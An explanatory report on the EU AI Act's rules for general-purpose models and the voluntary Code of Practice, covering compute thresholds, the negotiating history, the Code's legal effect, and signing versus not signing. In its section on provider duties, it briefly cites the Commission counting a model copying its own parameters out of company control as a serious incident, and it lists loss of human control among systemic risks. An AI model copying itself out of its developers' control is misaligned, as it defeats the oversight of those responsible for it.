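# The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a voluntary code within binding law

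## What are the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and where does the Code fit?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary European Union document for companies that develop large AI models, such as those behind chatbots and image generators. Companies that sign it, called signatories, commit to measures on documentation, copyright and safety. The Code gives companies one way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding whether or not they sign.

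The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since 1 August 2024. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes it as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI anywhere. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products and services, and the rules depend on how risky the use is. It bans nine practices, including social scoring. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs, must meet heavy requirements. Most other systems face few or none.

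A large language model fits badly into that scheme because it has no single use. The same model can draft emails, write code and be part of another company's recruitment tool. The Act therefore has a separate chapter for models, Chapter V, which sets duties for the companies behind them. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which left the core duties for models unchanged. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the old and new wording together.

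### Which models the rules cover

In the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many other products. This definition has no numerical threshold, so a company could argue at length about whether its model qualifies. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler test. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

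The Commission chose computing power because it combines the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and the number of training examples in a single figure. This figure grows roughly with the product of the two, so doubling both takes about four times the computing. A figure of 10^23 is typical for a model with one billion parameters trained on a large amount of data.

A model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the rules even if its training used 10^24 operations, while a model below the test's threshold is covered if it can do a wide range of tasks. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

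The duties fall on the provider, which is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. They apply wherever the company has its headquarters and whether or not it charges for the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, even internal use can count as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. Most companies that adapt someone else's model don't have these duties, because they become providers only when the adaptation takes more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Even then, they need to document only their own changes.

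### The 10^25 threshold

Providers of some models have extra duties because their models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. This risk is specific to the most capable models and can spread at scale through the products built on them. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since this is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the figure for a general-purpose model.

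The count includes the computing used to generate private synthetic data, even data that is later discarded. If a company generates 100 pieces and trains on the best ten, the computing behind all 100 goes into the total. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Notification may be due before training starts, because the Commission expects providers to estimate the total before the main training run.

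A provider whose model exceeds the computing threshold may argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission puts the burden of proof on the provider, and the extra duties continue to apply while it considers the argument. It will not accept safeguards as a reason for exemption, because a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risk and the provider is required to have safeguards anyway. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcement.

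The 10^25 threshold is becoming outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that it dated from 2023 and that observers expected tens of models to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. A review was among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relied on an internal note. The amended Act of July 2026 still uses 10^25.

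A fixed compute threshold covers more models as companies use more computing power for training. The test behind the threshold is a comparison with the most advanced models, so that standard rises as those models improve. As the gap between the two grows, the boundary will depend more on arguments between individual providers and the Commission.

### What every provider owes

Under Article 53, providers of general-purpose models must do four things:

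1. Keep technical documentation of the model up to date, including its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, and supply it to the authorities on request.
2. Give downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own products, enough information to understand what it can and cannot do and to meet their own duties under the Act.
3. Put in place a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, they must identify and respect the reservations by which authors and publishers opt out of having their works mined for data.
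4. Publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers of free and open-source models do not have to prepare technical documentation or give information to downstream providers if they publish the model's parameters and do not make money from the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk.

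Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks that could come from the models' development, release or use. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), these risks include harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and threats to cybersecurity and fundamental rights.

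Providers must also track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. These incidents include deaths and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission also counts serious security breaches, including a model copying its own parameters out of the company's control. Finally, providers must ensure an "adequate level" of cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

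These duties apply to any company that places a general-purpose model on the market, whether or not it signs the Code. The company can choose to prove that it complies either by following the Code or by what the Act calls "alternative adequate means", which the Commission then assesses.

The Act's wording leaves much open, including how detailed "sufficiently detailed" must be. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity but doesn't specify whether a company must be able to keep out a lone hacker or a foreign intelligence service, and the difference in cost is enormous. The Code fills in many of these gaps.

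### Where the Code fits

Article 56 tasks the AI Office with encouraging and facilitating codes of practice that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts with input from many interested parties. Its Transparency and Copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 and are open to every provider. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is adequate for demonstrating compliance.

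The Code is also a stopgap that the Act lets providers rely on until a harmonised standard is available. Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

The general-purpose Code is easy to confuse with another voluntary code, on labelling AI-generated content. In July 2026 Xinhua reported that more than 180 organisations had signed a code of practice, but this was the labelling code, which covers the Act's transparency rules on AI systems. Far fewer organisations have signed the general-purpose Code.

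### The AI Office and the AI Board

The AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose models, is part of the European Commission rather than an independent agency. The Act treats any reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. Only the Commission can supervise and enforce the Act's rules for these models, so a national authority that wants action against a provider has to ask the Commission. The Office both facilitates the Code and enforces the duties that the Code interprets.

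The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model (with access to source code if necessary), require a provider to reduce a risk, and order a model off the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with €100 billion would face a maximum fine of €3 billion. The staff is small for such powers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people.

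The AI Board has one representative from each member state, one of whom chairs it. The AI Office provides its secretariat and attends without a vote. The Board advises and cannot issue fines or orders. It matters to the Code mainly because of its role in the adequacy assessment, the official finding that a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Under the original Act, the AI Office and the Board made that assessment together. Since the July 2026 amendment, the Commission makes it, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, so national governments can influence the decision but no longer share in making it.

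### The timetable

The rules arrived in stages, which the Commission lays out in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties begin for models that reach the market from then on |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin, including fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |

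For a year, providers had legal duties that the Commission had no power to enforce. Providers of models with systemic risk already had to notify the Commission, but a company that ignored its duties faced no fine at the time. Enforcement began on schedule, even though the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems to December 2027 and for others to August 2028.

Models already on the market in July 2025 are a significant exception, and their providers have until August 2027 to comply. Updating such a model does not by itself end the grace period, because the Commission treats a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model's lifecycle.

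### Self-regulation, co-regulation and pre-emption

The Code is a form of co-regulation, in which a law sets the duties and a negotiated instrument details how to meet them. It differs from self-regulation, in which an industry sets and polices its own rules, because the Act would bind providers even if nobody had signed the Code.

The worry about voluntary rules is that they can keep stricter ones from coming about. This is pre-emption in the sense that matters here: the displacement of stricter binding rules by voluntary ones. (Lawyers also use the word for one government's law overriding another's, which is a different subject.)

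In an invented case, a parliament is drafting a law that would limit delivery drones to 55 decibels over homes at night. The drone companies publish a pledge to stay under 65 where practicable. Legislators decide that the industry is already dealing with the problem and drop the bill. Residents are left with noise of up to 65 decibels, and they have no law to complain under when drones are louder than that.

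The AI Act does not fit that story, because the law came first. But suppose the parliament passes its law, the law requires only an "adequate" limit on noise, and a code negotiated with the companies then sets the limit at 65. The limit of 55 is still lost, even though the statute carries real fines.

A code that sits on top of binding duties could still displace stricter rules if its modest measures come to define what "adequate" means. Enforcement could have the same effect. The Commission has said that for companies that adhere to the Code, it will focus on monitoring whether they follow it, and a company can follow a code faithfully while doing less than the law, read on its own, would require.

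## Why did the law rely on a voluntary code at all?

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, so there was nothing for a code to explain. Because the proposal regulated AI by its use, the developer of a language model inside a high-risk product would have had no duties for the model itself. Lawmakers added rules for models over the next two and a half years and turned to codes only in the last few months of that period.

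The Act needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments. Each adopted a position on the Commission's proposal, and they then negotiated, with the Commission present, in closed meetings called trilogues. Nobody publishes minutes of these meetings, but Council papers, lobbying documents and press reports make it fairly clear who proposed what and when. The negotiators' reasons for agreeing to the final text mostly have to be inferred.

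### The Council's and Parliament's proposals

Member states' governments started working on the problem before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They take turns holding the presidency of the Council, which leads the Council's side of negotiations. According to Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk*, the French presidency drafted certain obligations for general-purpose AI that might end up in high-risk uses. The Czech presidency that followed wanted such AI to meet all the high-risk obligations.

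The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release. Under that position, the Commission would later adapt the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems through implementing acts, which are binding measures it adopts under a power given by a law.

Parliament took longer, and the excitement over ChatGPT strongly influenced its work. In March 2023 its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Parliament had dropped that idea by the time it voted in June. It instead created a category of "foundation models", meaning models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks, and gave their providers duties in the law itself.

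Under Parliament's Article 28b, providers would have had to show the authorities how they had dealt with reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Providers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. These duties would have forced companies to change their practices. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) cites a Stanford University study that found providers largely fell short of them and scored especially low on copyrighted data and energy use.

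The Council wanted the Commission to write the detailed rules, and Parliament wanted to put the main ones in the statute. Neither proposed codes of practice for general-purpose AI models.

### The first proposals for a code

The idea behind the Code appeared in negotiating documents in October 2023, a month before France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper that might seem to be its origin. Spain, which then held the Council presidency, set out a plan in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note dated 17 October. Under the plan, all providers of foundation models would have to document and evaluate them. Providers of "very capable" models would also have to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and submit to tests by outside experts and regular checks by independent auditors.

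The presidency proposed a voluntary code to help with that last duty, because knowledge of systemic risks and of the tools to address them was "still evolving". Providers would draw up the code in a forum run by the AI Office, and the Commission would endorse it. The final Act has a similar arrangement, in which the law sets a duty and a code explains how to meet it.

Google asked for a code in the same month, for a different purpose. Its lobbying paper *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) proposed binding rules only for general-purpose systems in high-risk applications. The Commission would separately set up a "code of practice" with industry and AI experts for the most advanced models. Voluntary codes or similar forums would settle how to assess risks, which models to cover and what safeguards were appropriate. Google objected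 to the same categories that appear in the presidency's note, so it had probably seen that plan or an earlier version. It is unknown whether Google or the presidency thought of a code first.

### The three-government non-paper

France and Germany disliked the presidency's tiers, and on 18 November they joined Italy in proposing something much lighter. The three governments set out their position in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a non-paper, which is an informal document that governments use to float a position. They argued that the risks lie in the uses of AI "rather than in the technology itself". For foundation models, they opposed "un-tested norms" and asked for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in the meantime.

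The mandatory part was a model card, a fact sheet that each developer would make available, with details such as the number of parameters, the intended use, known limitations, and the results of studies on bias and security. A governance body could help write guidelines and check that developers applied them. Companies could report one another for breaking the code, and the authority would publicize suspected violations where transparency required it.

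At first, developers that broke the code would face no sanctions, only bad publicity at worst. The EU could create sanctions later if developers repeatedly broke the code's transparency requirements and failed to correct the problem, but only after an observation period and an impact assessment.

*Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, a report by the Brussels news service Agence Europe, called this a U-turn, which slightly overstates the change. The Council's 2022 position, which member governments had adopted unanimously, regulated general-purpose *systems*, and the non-paper still accepted rules for those. The three governments rejected binding rules for the underlying *models*, which Parliament wanted and the Spanish presidency had been moving towards.

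The disagreement was about who can control the risk. Suppose a ten-person firm builds a recruitment tool on a large company's language model, and the model ranks women lower for engineering jobs. If the law regulates only uses, the small firm is responsible. It can test its own tool and refuse to sell it, but it can't inspect the training data or retrain the model. The three governments argued that a model card would give the firm the information it needed. Their critics thought information alone was not enough and that the developer should have to deal with risks at the source.

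### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the larger companies

The usual explanation for the non-paper is that two European start-ups, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, won over their governments. Much of the detail comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, and from allied groups that monitor lobbying.

Mistral's best-known lobbyist was Cédric O, a co-founding adviser to the company and former French minister for digital affairs. As a minister in 2022, he had called for more regulation, but he later wrote that the Act's provisions on foundation models would effectively ban European large language models. He also helped launch an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of disproportionate compliance costs.

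In Germany, Aleph Alpha met ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). The watchdog LobbyControl obtained papers in which the company insisted that the law should regulate applications rather than models. The German government took the same position, which also appears in the non-paper.

The access and the arguments are therefore documented. It is plausible that they changed the governments' minds, but this is an inference. Both governments also wanted a national AI industry for their own reasons, and might have resisted rules for models without much prompting. Some also suspected that Mistral had been lobbying on Microsoft's behalf. After the two companies announced a partnership in February 2024, Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to look into it. Corporate Europe Observatory reports the suspicion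 but has no proof.

The start-ups reportedly asked for models to be left unregulated, not for a code. The evidence that industry wanted a code, or something like it, comes from larger companies and industry groups. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, told Corporate Europe Observatory that Microsoft staff had pressed her in March 2023 for voluntary commitments. Google's paper came in October. On 27 November, six technology and industry groups asked negotiators to allow "a process of co-regulation".

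Industry met with senior Commission officials about AI far more often than civil society did. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that these officials had held in 2023 by the time of its study, of which 84 were with industry and trade associations and twelve were with civil society.

### What the final negotiations kept

The Commission circulated a compromise the day after the non-paper. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing in *AI Act at risk* (2023), the compromise kept the tiers but weakened regulation overall, and it had become the basis for further talks.

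Parliament's negotiators would accept a code only alongside binding duties. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports that they held to this position at a meeting on 27 November. They wanted basic obligations for foundation models generally, and binding rules on evaluation, testing and cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. The Spanish presidency replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct.

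Its written draft was less rigid. A second Council of the EU note, dated 28 November and under the same title as the October one, included what the presidency called "only very limited obligations". Providers could show that they met them by following a code of practice. The draft also contained much of the vocabulary of the final Act, including "general-purpose AI model", "high-impact capabilities" and "alternative adequate means". Comparing the texts gives the best available picture of what changed:

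| | Presidency plan, 17 October 2023 | Presidency draft, 28 November 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold for extra duties | No figure; pegged to the most capable models expected in 2024–25 | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Tests by outside experts | Required for very capable models | Not among providers' duties | Not among providers' duties |
| Assessing and mitigating systemic risk | Required | Required | Required |
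| Legal effect of following a code | Not specified | Presumption of conformity, once the Commission approves the code | A way to demonstrate compliance, without that presumption |

Under a presumption of conformity, the authorities assume that a company complies unless someone shows otherwise. Parliament and the Council left this presumption out of the final text for codes, so the Code gave companies less legal protection than the presidency had planned. They also lowered the computing threshold tenfold, which brought more models under the extra duties. No public record explains either change. Both moved the text towards what Parliament favoured, so its negotiators may well have pushed for them.

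The negotiators provisionally agreed on the rules for models on 6 and 7 December, in the first 22 hours of a trilogue that lasted more than 37. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* reported that the codes would complement the rules rather than replace them. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024.

Observers disagreed about who had won. Agence Europe thought Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that most of the binding obligations Parliament had proposed were gone, and that GPT-4 was the only system above the threshold at the time. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, called the final Act "perfectly manageable".

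Parliament won on the main legal question. The Act itself imposes the duties, backs them with fines and sets two tiers, all of which France, Germany and Italy had opposed. But Parliament had wanted every provider of a foundation model to deal with foreseeable risks, and the Act requires this only of providers of models with systemic risk. The three governments got codes, but only to support the statutory duties. The requirement for outside testing was gone before the final trilogue began.

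### Were the reasons for a code good ones?

*The AI Acts GPAI Code Hidden Policy Choices* (2025) recounts how critics in continental Europe often dismissed industry's early codes as inadequate substitutes for law, while Britain had a longer tradition of using codes. Attitudes shifted partly because digital technology was changing quickly, and partly because an EU directive on unfair commercial practices had given codes a legal backstop.

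The pace of change was also the main argument in 2023. Google warned that the Act could become obsolete very quickly if it defined how to measure a model's capabilities. It added that if lawmakers had set specific tools and methods through implementing acts, those would already be out of date. Google had a point, since the one precise technical number that lawmakers put in the Act, the 10^25 threshold, already looks old.

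Expertise was another reason. In 2023 there were no settled standards for testing advanced models, and the companies that built them had much of the relevant knowledge. A code could be ready sooner than harmonised standards, and the Act set 2 May 2025 as the deadline, nine months after its entry into force. The three governments had made a similar argument when they proposed codes "in the meantime" and European standards as a later tool.

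These are good reasons for keeping technical detail out of the statute, but weaker ones for making it voluntary. Under the Council's 2022 plan, the Commission could have set out the detail in an implementing act, which would have bound every provider and could have been updated without reopening the law. A code draws directly on what developers know and may be quicker to write, but it also lets them help interpret their own duties. As a fallback, lawmakers allowed the Commission to adopt binding common rules if a code is not finished in time or proves inadequate.

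Most public objections in November 2023 were to using codes in place of law. Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* called "mandatory self-regulation" an oxymoron and argued that relying on the industry to regulate itself would be a mistake. Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* described voluntary codes and model cards as "weak substitutes for mandatory regulation" and said that controls have to begin upstream, with the model. Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, urged the three governments to stop delaying and let negotiators write human rights protections into law.

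The December deal resolved much of this by setting binding duties that ranked above the code. It did not settle how demanding the code would be, and the code's drafters had not yet been chosen.

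## What does signing the Code change in law?

Signing the Code affects how a company can prove that it complies with the AI Act and how closely the Commission is likely to examine the company. Signing does not change the company's obligations under the Act or the maximum fine it faces.

### No presumption of conformity

Under Article 53(4), providers may "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published, but signing the Code does not give them a presumption of conformity. Only providers that meet a harmonised standard get that presumption, and only for the duties the standard covers. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Article 55(2) sets the same rules for the extra duties on models with systemic risk. The July 2026 amendment did not change either provision,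 as Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows.

Lawmakers left the presumption out for codes in the 2023 negotiations. They restated the point in recital 41 of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, where they wrote that codes "have limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity" (*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*). Recitals set out lawmakers' reasons at the start of an EU law. They aren't binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the law's articles.

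The same recital appears to cite the wrong article. It names Articles 53(4) and 54(2) as the provisions under which companies can rely on codes, but Article 54(2) is about the representative that a company from outside the EU must appoint. Lawmakers almost certainly meant Article 55(2).

Suppose an intruder steals the parameters of a model whose provider had carried out every security measure in the Code. If those measures came from a harmonised standard, the Commission would have to presume that the security was adequate unless it had evidence to the contrary. Because they come from the Code, which carries no such presumption, the provider can offer them as evidence, but the Commission is free to conclude that this model needed more. The law firm Crowell & Moring likewise says in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* that following the Code is not in itself conclusive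 evidence of compliance.

The difference is probably smaller in practice than it sounds. The Commission has found that the Code covers the duties, and a company that had followed the whole Code would cite this in court. The Commission would also have to establish an infringement before fining any company, whether or not it had signed. The presumption would matter most in a borderline case, or if the Commission came to think the Code was too weak.

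### The standards that could give it

No company can currently get the presumption for a general-purpose model, because no harmonised standard for these models exists. The Commission described the process for creating such standards in a reply to the European Ombudsman. It asks one or more of the three European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, to write a standard, then reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Companies that follow the standard get the legal benefit only after this publication. Article 40(1) of the Act provides for the same effect for general-purpose models, as ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* sets out.

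The Commission does not appear to have taken the first step for these models, which is to request standards. Article 40(2), in the text on Springlex, obliges it to request standards for high-risk systems "without undue delay", but to request them for model providers' duties only "as applicable", which gives it much more discretion. Its existing request to CEN and CENELEC is about high-risk systems. In November 2025, *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission was holding off on standards for models because it wanted to test the Code first. Bertuzzi thought this could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. There has been no public sign of a request since.

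Standards for other parts of the Act are being adopted, which may cause confusion. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, a quality management standard, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* describes it as primarily for organisations that market high-risk systems. A model provider could also follow it, and the AI Office may consider technical standards when it looks at a provider's governance or cybersecurity. Following the standard would be useful evidence, but it would not create a presumption that the provider meets Articles 53 and 55.

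The Code is officially temporary, but on Bertuzzi's timetable companies would use it for five years or more. Under the Act, providers may rely on a code "until a harmonised standard is published", but the Act does not settle whether a standard on cybersecurity alone would end their reliance on the rest of the Code. The sensible reading is that each standard would replace only the part of the Code covering the same duty.

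### What a signatory gains

The European Commission's FAQ sets no deadline for signing the Code. To sign, a provider sends the AI Office a form signed by someone who can bind the company, such as a senior executive. But according to the Commission's invitation, *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), providers who sign "signal their intent to adhere". They don't have to prove when they sign that they have carried out any of the measures.

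The main benefit of signing is that the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code. This should narrow investigations, because officials can check the Code's measures one at a time instead of first having to work out what, for example, "adequate" cybersecurity means for a particular model. The Commission says this gives signatories greater predictability and a lighter administrative burden.

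How predictable the Code is depends on how precise it is, and in places it leaves a lot to the company. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that existing requirements give providers considerable discretion over how they evaluate, document and report biological risks. Methods and reporting formats differ so much that the results are hard to compare. Martino Lena (2026) argues more broadly in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs'* that providers decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and are not required to disclose these as decisions. An official can then confirm that a company ran its tests without learning why it stopped when it did.

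Signatories can also expect fewer requests for information. The Commission says that companies that don't follow the Code "may" receive more requests for information, and for access to their models for evaluation, throughout a model's life. Its reason is that officials know less about how those companies comply, so they need more detail, including about each later modification. The Commission doesn't promise signatories any particular number of requests, and they must still answer the ones they get. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

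A signatory that breaches the Act may get a lower fine. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), the Commission may treat commitments "implemented in line with a code" as a mitigating factor, depending on the circumstances. A company that signed the Code but ignored it would have no implemented commitments to cite. The guidelines set no percentage for the reduction. It would most benefit a company that followed the Code closely but still breached the Act, which is possible because following the Code creates no presumption of conformity.

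The AI Office has said that if new signatories don't carry out every commitment immediately after signing, it "will not necessarily" consider them in breach of the Code. It will assume good faith and work with them. The FAQ gives the cybersecurity measures as an example of something that takes time. But the stated reason for this leniency is that the Code had only just come out in July 2025. A company that signs in December 2026 will have had 17 months to prepare, and would have a weaker case for the same treatment.

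Companies can ask for some leniency without signing the Code. In its guidelines, the Commission invites any provider that expects difficulties to tell the AI Office how and when it will comply. The Commission also promised particular consideration for companies that had no model with systemic risk on the market before August 2025, and said it would take into account that outside evaluators are still few and their methods inconsistent.

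Most of these benefits come from the Commission's guidelines and FAQ, which describe how it intends to use its powers. The Commission has reserved the right to amend or withdraw the guidelines. The Act does not exempt signatories from these powers, and downstream providers can file a formal complaint against a signatory they think has broken the Act.

### What signing costs

The obvious disadvantage of signing is that a signatory takes on more specific commitments than the Act contains. Article 55 requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but doesn't specify how to divide the work. Under Commitment 8 of the Code, a signatory must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that the arrangement works. It must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

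Even this level of detail leaves room for argument. The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) is devoted entirely to how companies should interpret Commitment 8. It uses the methods that lawyers apply to legislation, considering the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule, along with general principles of EU law such as proportionality. It produces a set of priorities and a detailed checklist. A company that signs should therefore expect lawyers and officials to read the Code much as they would read a statute, even though it signed voluntarily.

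Signatories also have to be open about what they do. Article 56(5) directs the AI Office to aim for regular reports from them on how they have implemented their commitments and the results, with allowances for a company's size. Officials can later check the company against these reports. A company that keeps its methods private may prefer not to sign and to answer questions only when asked.

Breaking the Code is not in itself an offence under the Act. The Commission can fine a company for breaching its legal duties, but the Code is only one way of meeting them. A signatory that skips a measure has to show that it met the duty some other way. Breaking the Code could also have consequences under EU consumer law, where it can be a misleading practice for a trader to advertise that it is bound by a code and then break a firm commitment in it. Nobody seems to have tested whether that applies to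 this Code.

### What a company must do if it does not sign

A company that does not sign the Code has to explain more than a signatory does. It has to tell the AI Office what measures it has taken and how they ensure that it meets its duties. The Act does not specify the form of this explanation, but the Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its measures with those in the Code.

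For example, suppose a company that hasn't signed the Code compares its practices with Commitment 8. It has people who own, monitor and oversee risks but no internal team to provide assurance, so it records a gap. It might then argue that an outside auditor, who checks its risk management every six months and reports directly to the board, provides assurance at least as well. If the Commission agrees, the gap doesn't matter. If it disagrees, the company still hasn't broken the Code, but it may have failed to meet Article 55.

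A gap analysis is only a suggestion, and a company could make its case another way, but it would be hard to avoid comparison with the Code. GovAI notes that the Code informs how the Commission assesses the approaches of companies that haven't signed. An official who has spent a year checking signatories against the Code will naturally ask why another company does less. The Code therefore affects even companies that rejected it, which matters for whether it can displace stricter rules.

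The alternative route is still a real option. A company may have a safety method that suits its models better than the Code's, or an established process that it doesn't want to rebuild. It can also go further than the Code in one area and less far in another, as long as it meets each legal duty. But it has to persuade the Commission that the method itself is adequate, a step that signatories can mostly skip.

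### Signing one chapter, and leaving

A provider can sign only some of the Code's chapters. It then loses the Code's benefits for the duties covered by the chapters it did not sign, and has to show by other means that it meets those duties. In 2025, for example, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

The legal basis for signing only some chapters is a little weak. Article 56(7) lets providers whose models pose no systemic risk limit their adherence to the duties in Article 53, but it doesn't let providers of the most advanced models choose among the chapters. The Commission nevertheless published the Code as three separate documents and accepts separate signatures. Companies that benefit from this have no reason to challenge it, so the Court of Justice may never have to decide whether the documents are one code or three.

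A company with no model that poses systemic risk can still sign up to the Safety and Security chapter, but the AI Office expects it to specify which models the commitments will cover.

A signatory may withdraw at any time. It would keep all its legal duties and, like a company that never signed, would have to explain how it meets them. If the Code changes, signatures do not carry over automatically to the new version. The AI Office will invite signatories to sign again, so a company could sign the 2025 Code and decline the new one.

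### One model, three companies

Three hypothetical companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each release the same model in the EU in October 2026. Training took 4 × 10^25 operations, so the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, and the extra duties apply. The model is too new for the grace period that runs to August 2027. Alder has signed the whole Code, Birch only the Safety and Security chapter, and Cedar nothing.

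| Duty | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission that the model has crossed the threshold | Required | Required | Required |
| Technical documentation and information for downstream providers | Show that it follows the Transparency chapter | Explain its own measures | Explain its own measures |
| Copyright policy | Show that it follows the Copyright chapter | Explain its own measures | Explain its own measures |
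| Public summary of training content | Use the AI Office's template | Use the AI Office's template | Use the AI Office's template |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity | Show that it follows the Safety and Security chapter | Show that it follows the Safety and Security chapter | Explain its own measures |

The Act requires all three companies to use the same template for the training summary. Any company based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU, whatever it has signed.

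Suppose hackers steal each company's model parameters in the same way. All three companies must report the theft to the AI Office without undue delay. Officials would probably ask Alder and Birch whether they had carried out the Code's security measures. They would ask Cedar what its measures were and why it thought they were adequate, which could take several rounds of questions. If Cedar can show that its security was as good as the Code's, it should be no worse off under Article 55 than the other two.

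If the Commission found that all three had failed in their duty, it could fine each of them. Alder and Birch could ask for lower fines based on the measures they had implemented. Cedar could still argue that its breach was minor or brief, but it would have no commitments under the Code to cite.

Birch's position changes if the problem is copyright, for example if the model was trained on the works of publishers who had opted out of data mining. Birch never signed the Copyright chapter, so it has to defend its copyright policy without relying on the Code, just as Cedar does. Alder's signature would help very little if Alder had never put the chapter into practice. Of the three, the company with the best evidence of what it did is in the strongest position, and that could be Cedar.

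### How a code gets its status

Companies can rely on the Code because it went through the procedure in Article 56, which begins with drafting. The AI Office may invite all providers of general-purpose models and the national authorities to take part, and civil society groups, academics and other experts "may support the process". The Office and the AI Board must aim for a code that sets clear objectives and takes account of everyone affected.

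Article 56 also lists subjects for a code to cover, including how companies keep their documentation up to date, which systemic risks they should consider and how they should manage those risks. Another listed subject is how detailed the training summary should be, but the AI Office dealt with that in a template that every provider must fill in, instead of leaving it to the voluntary code.

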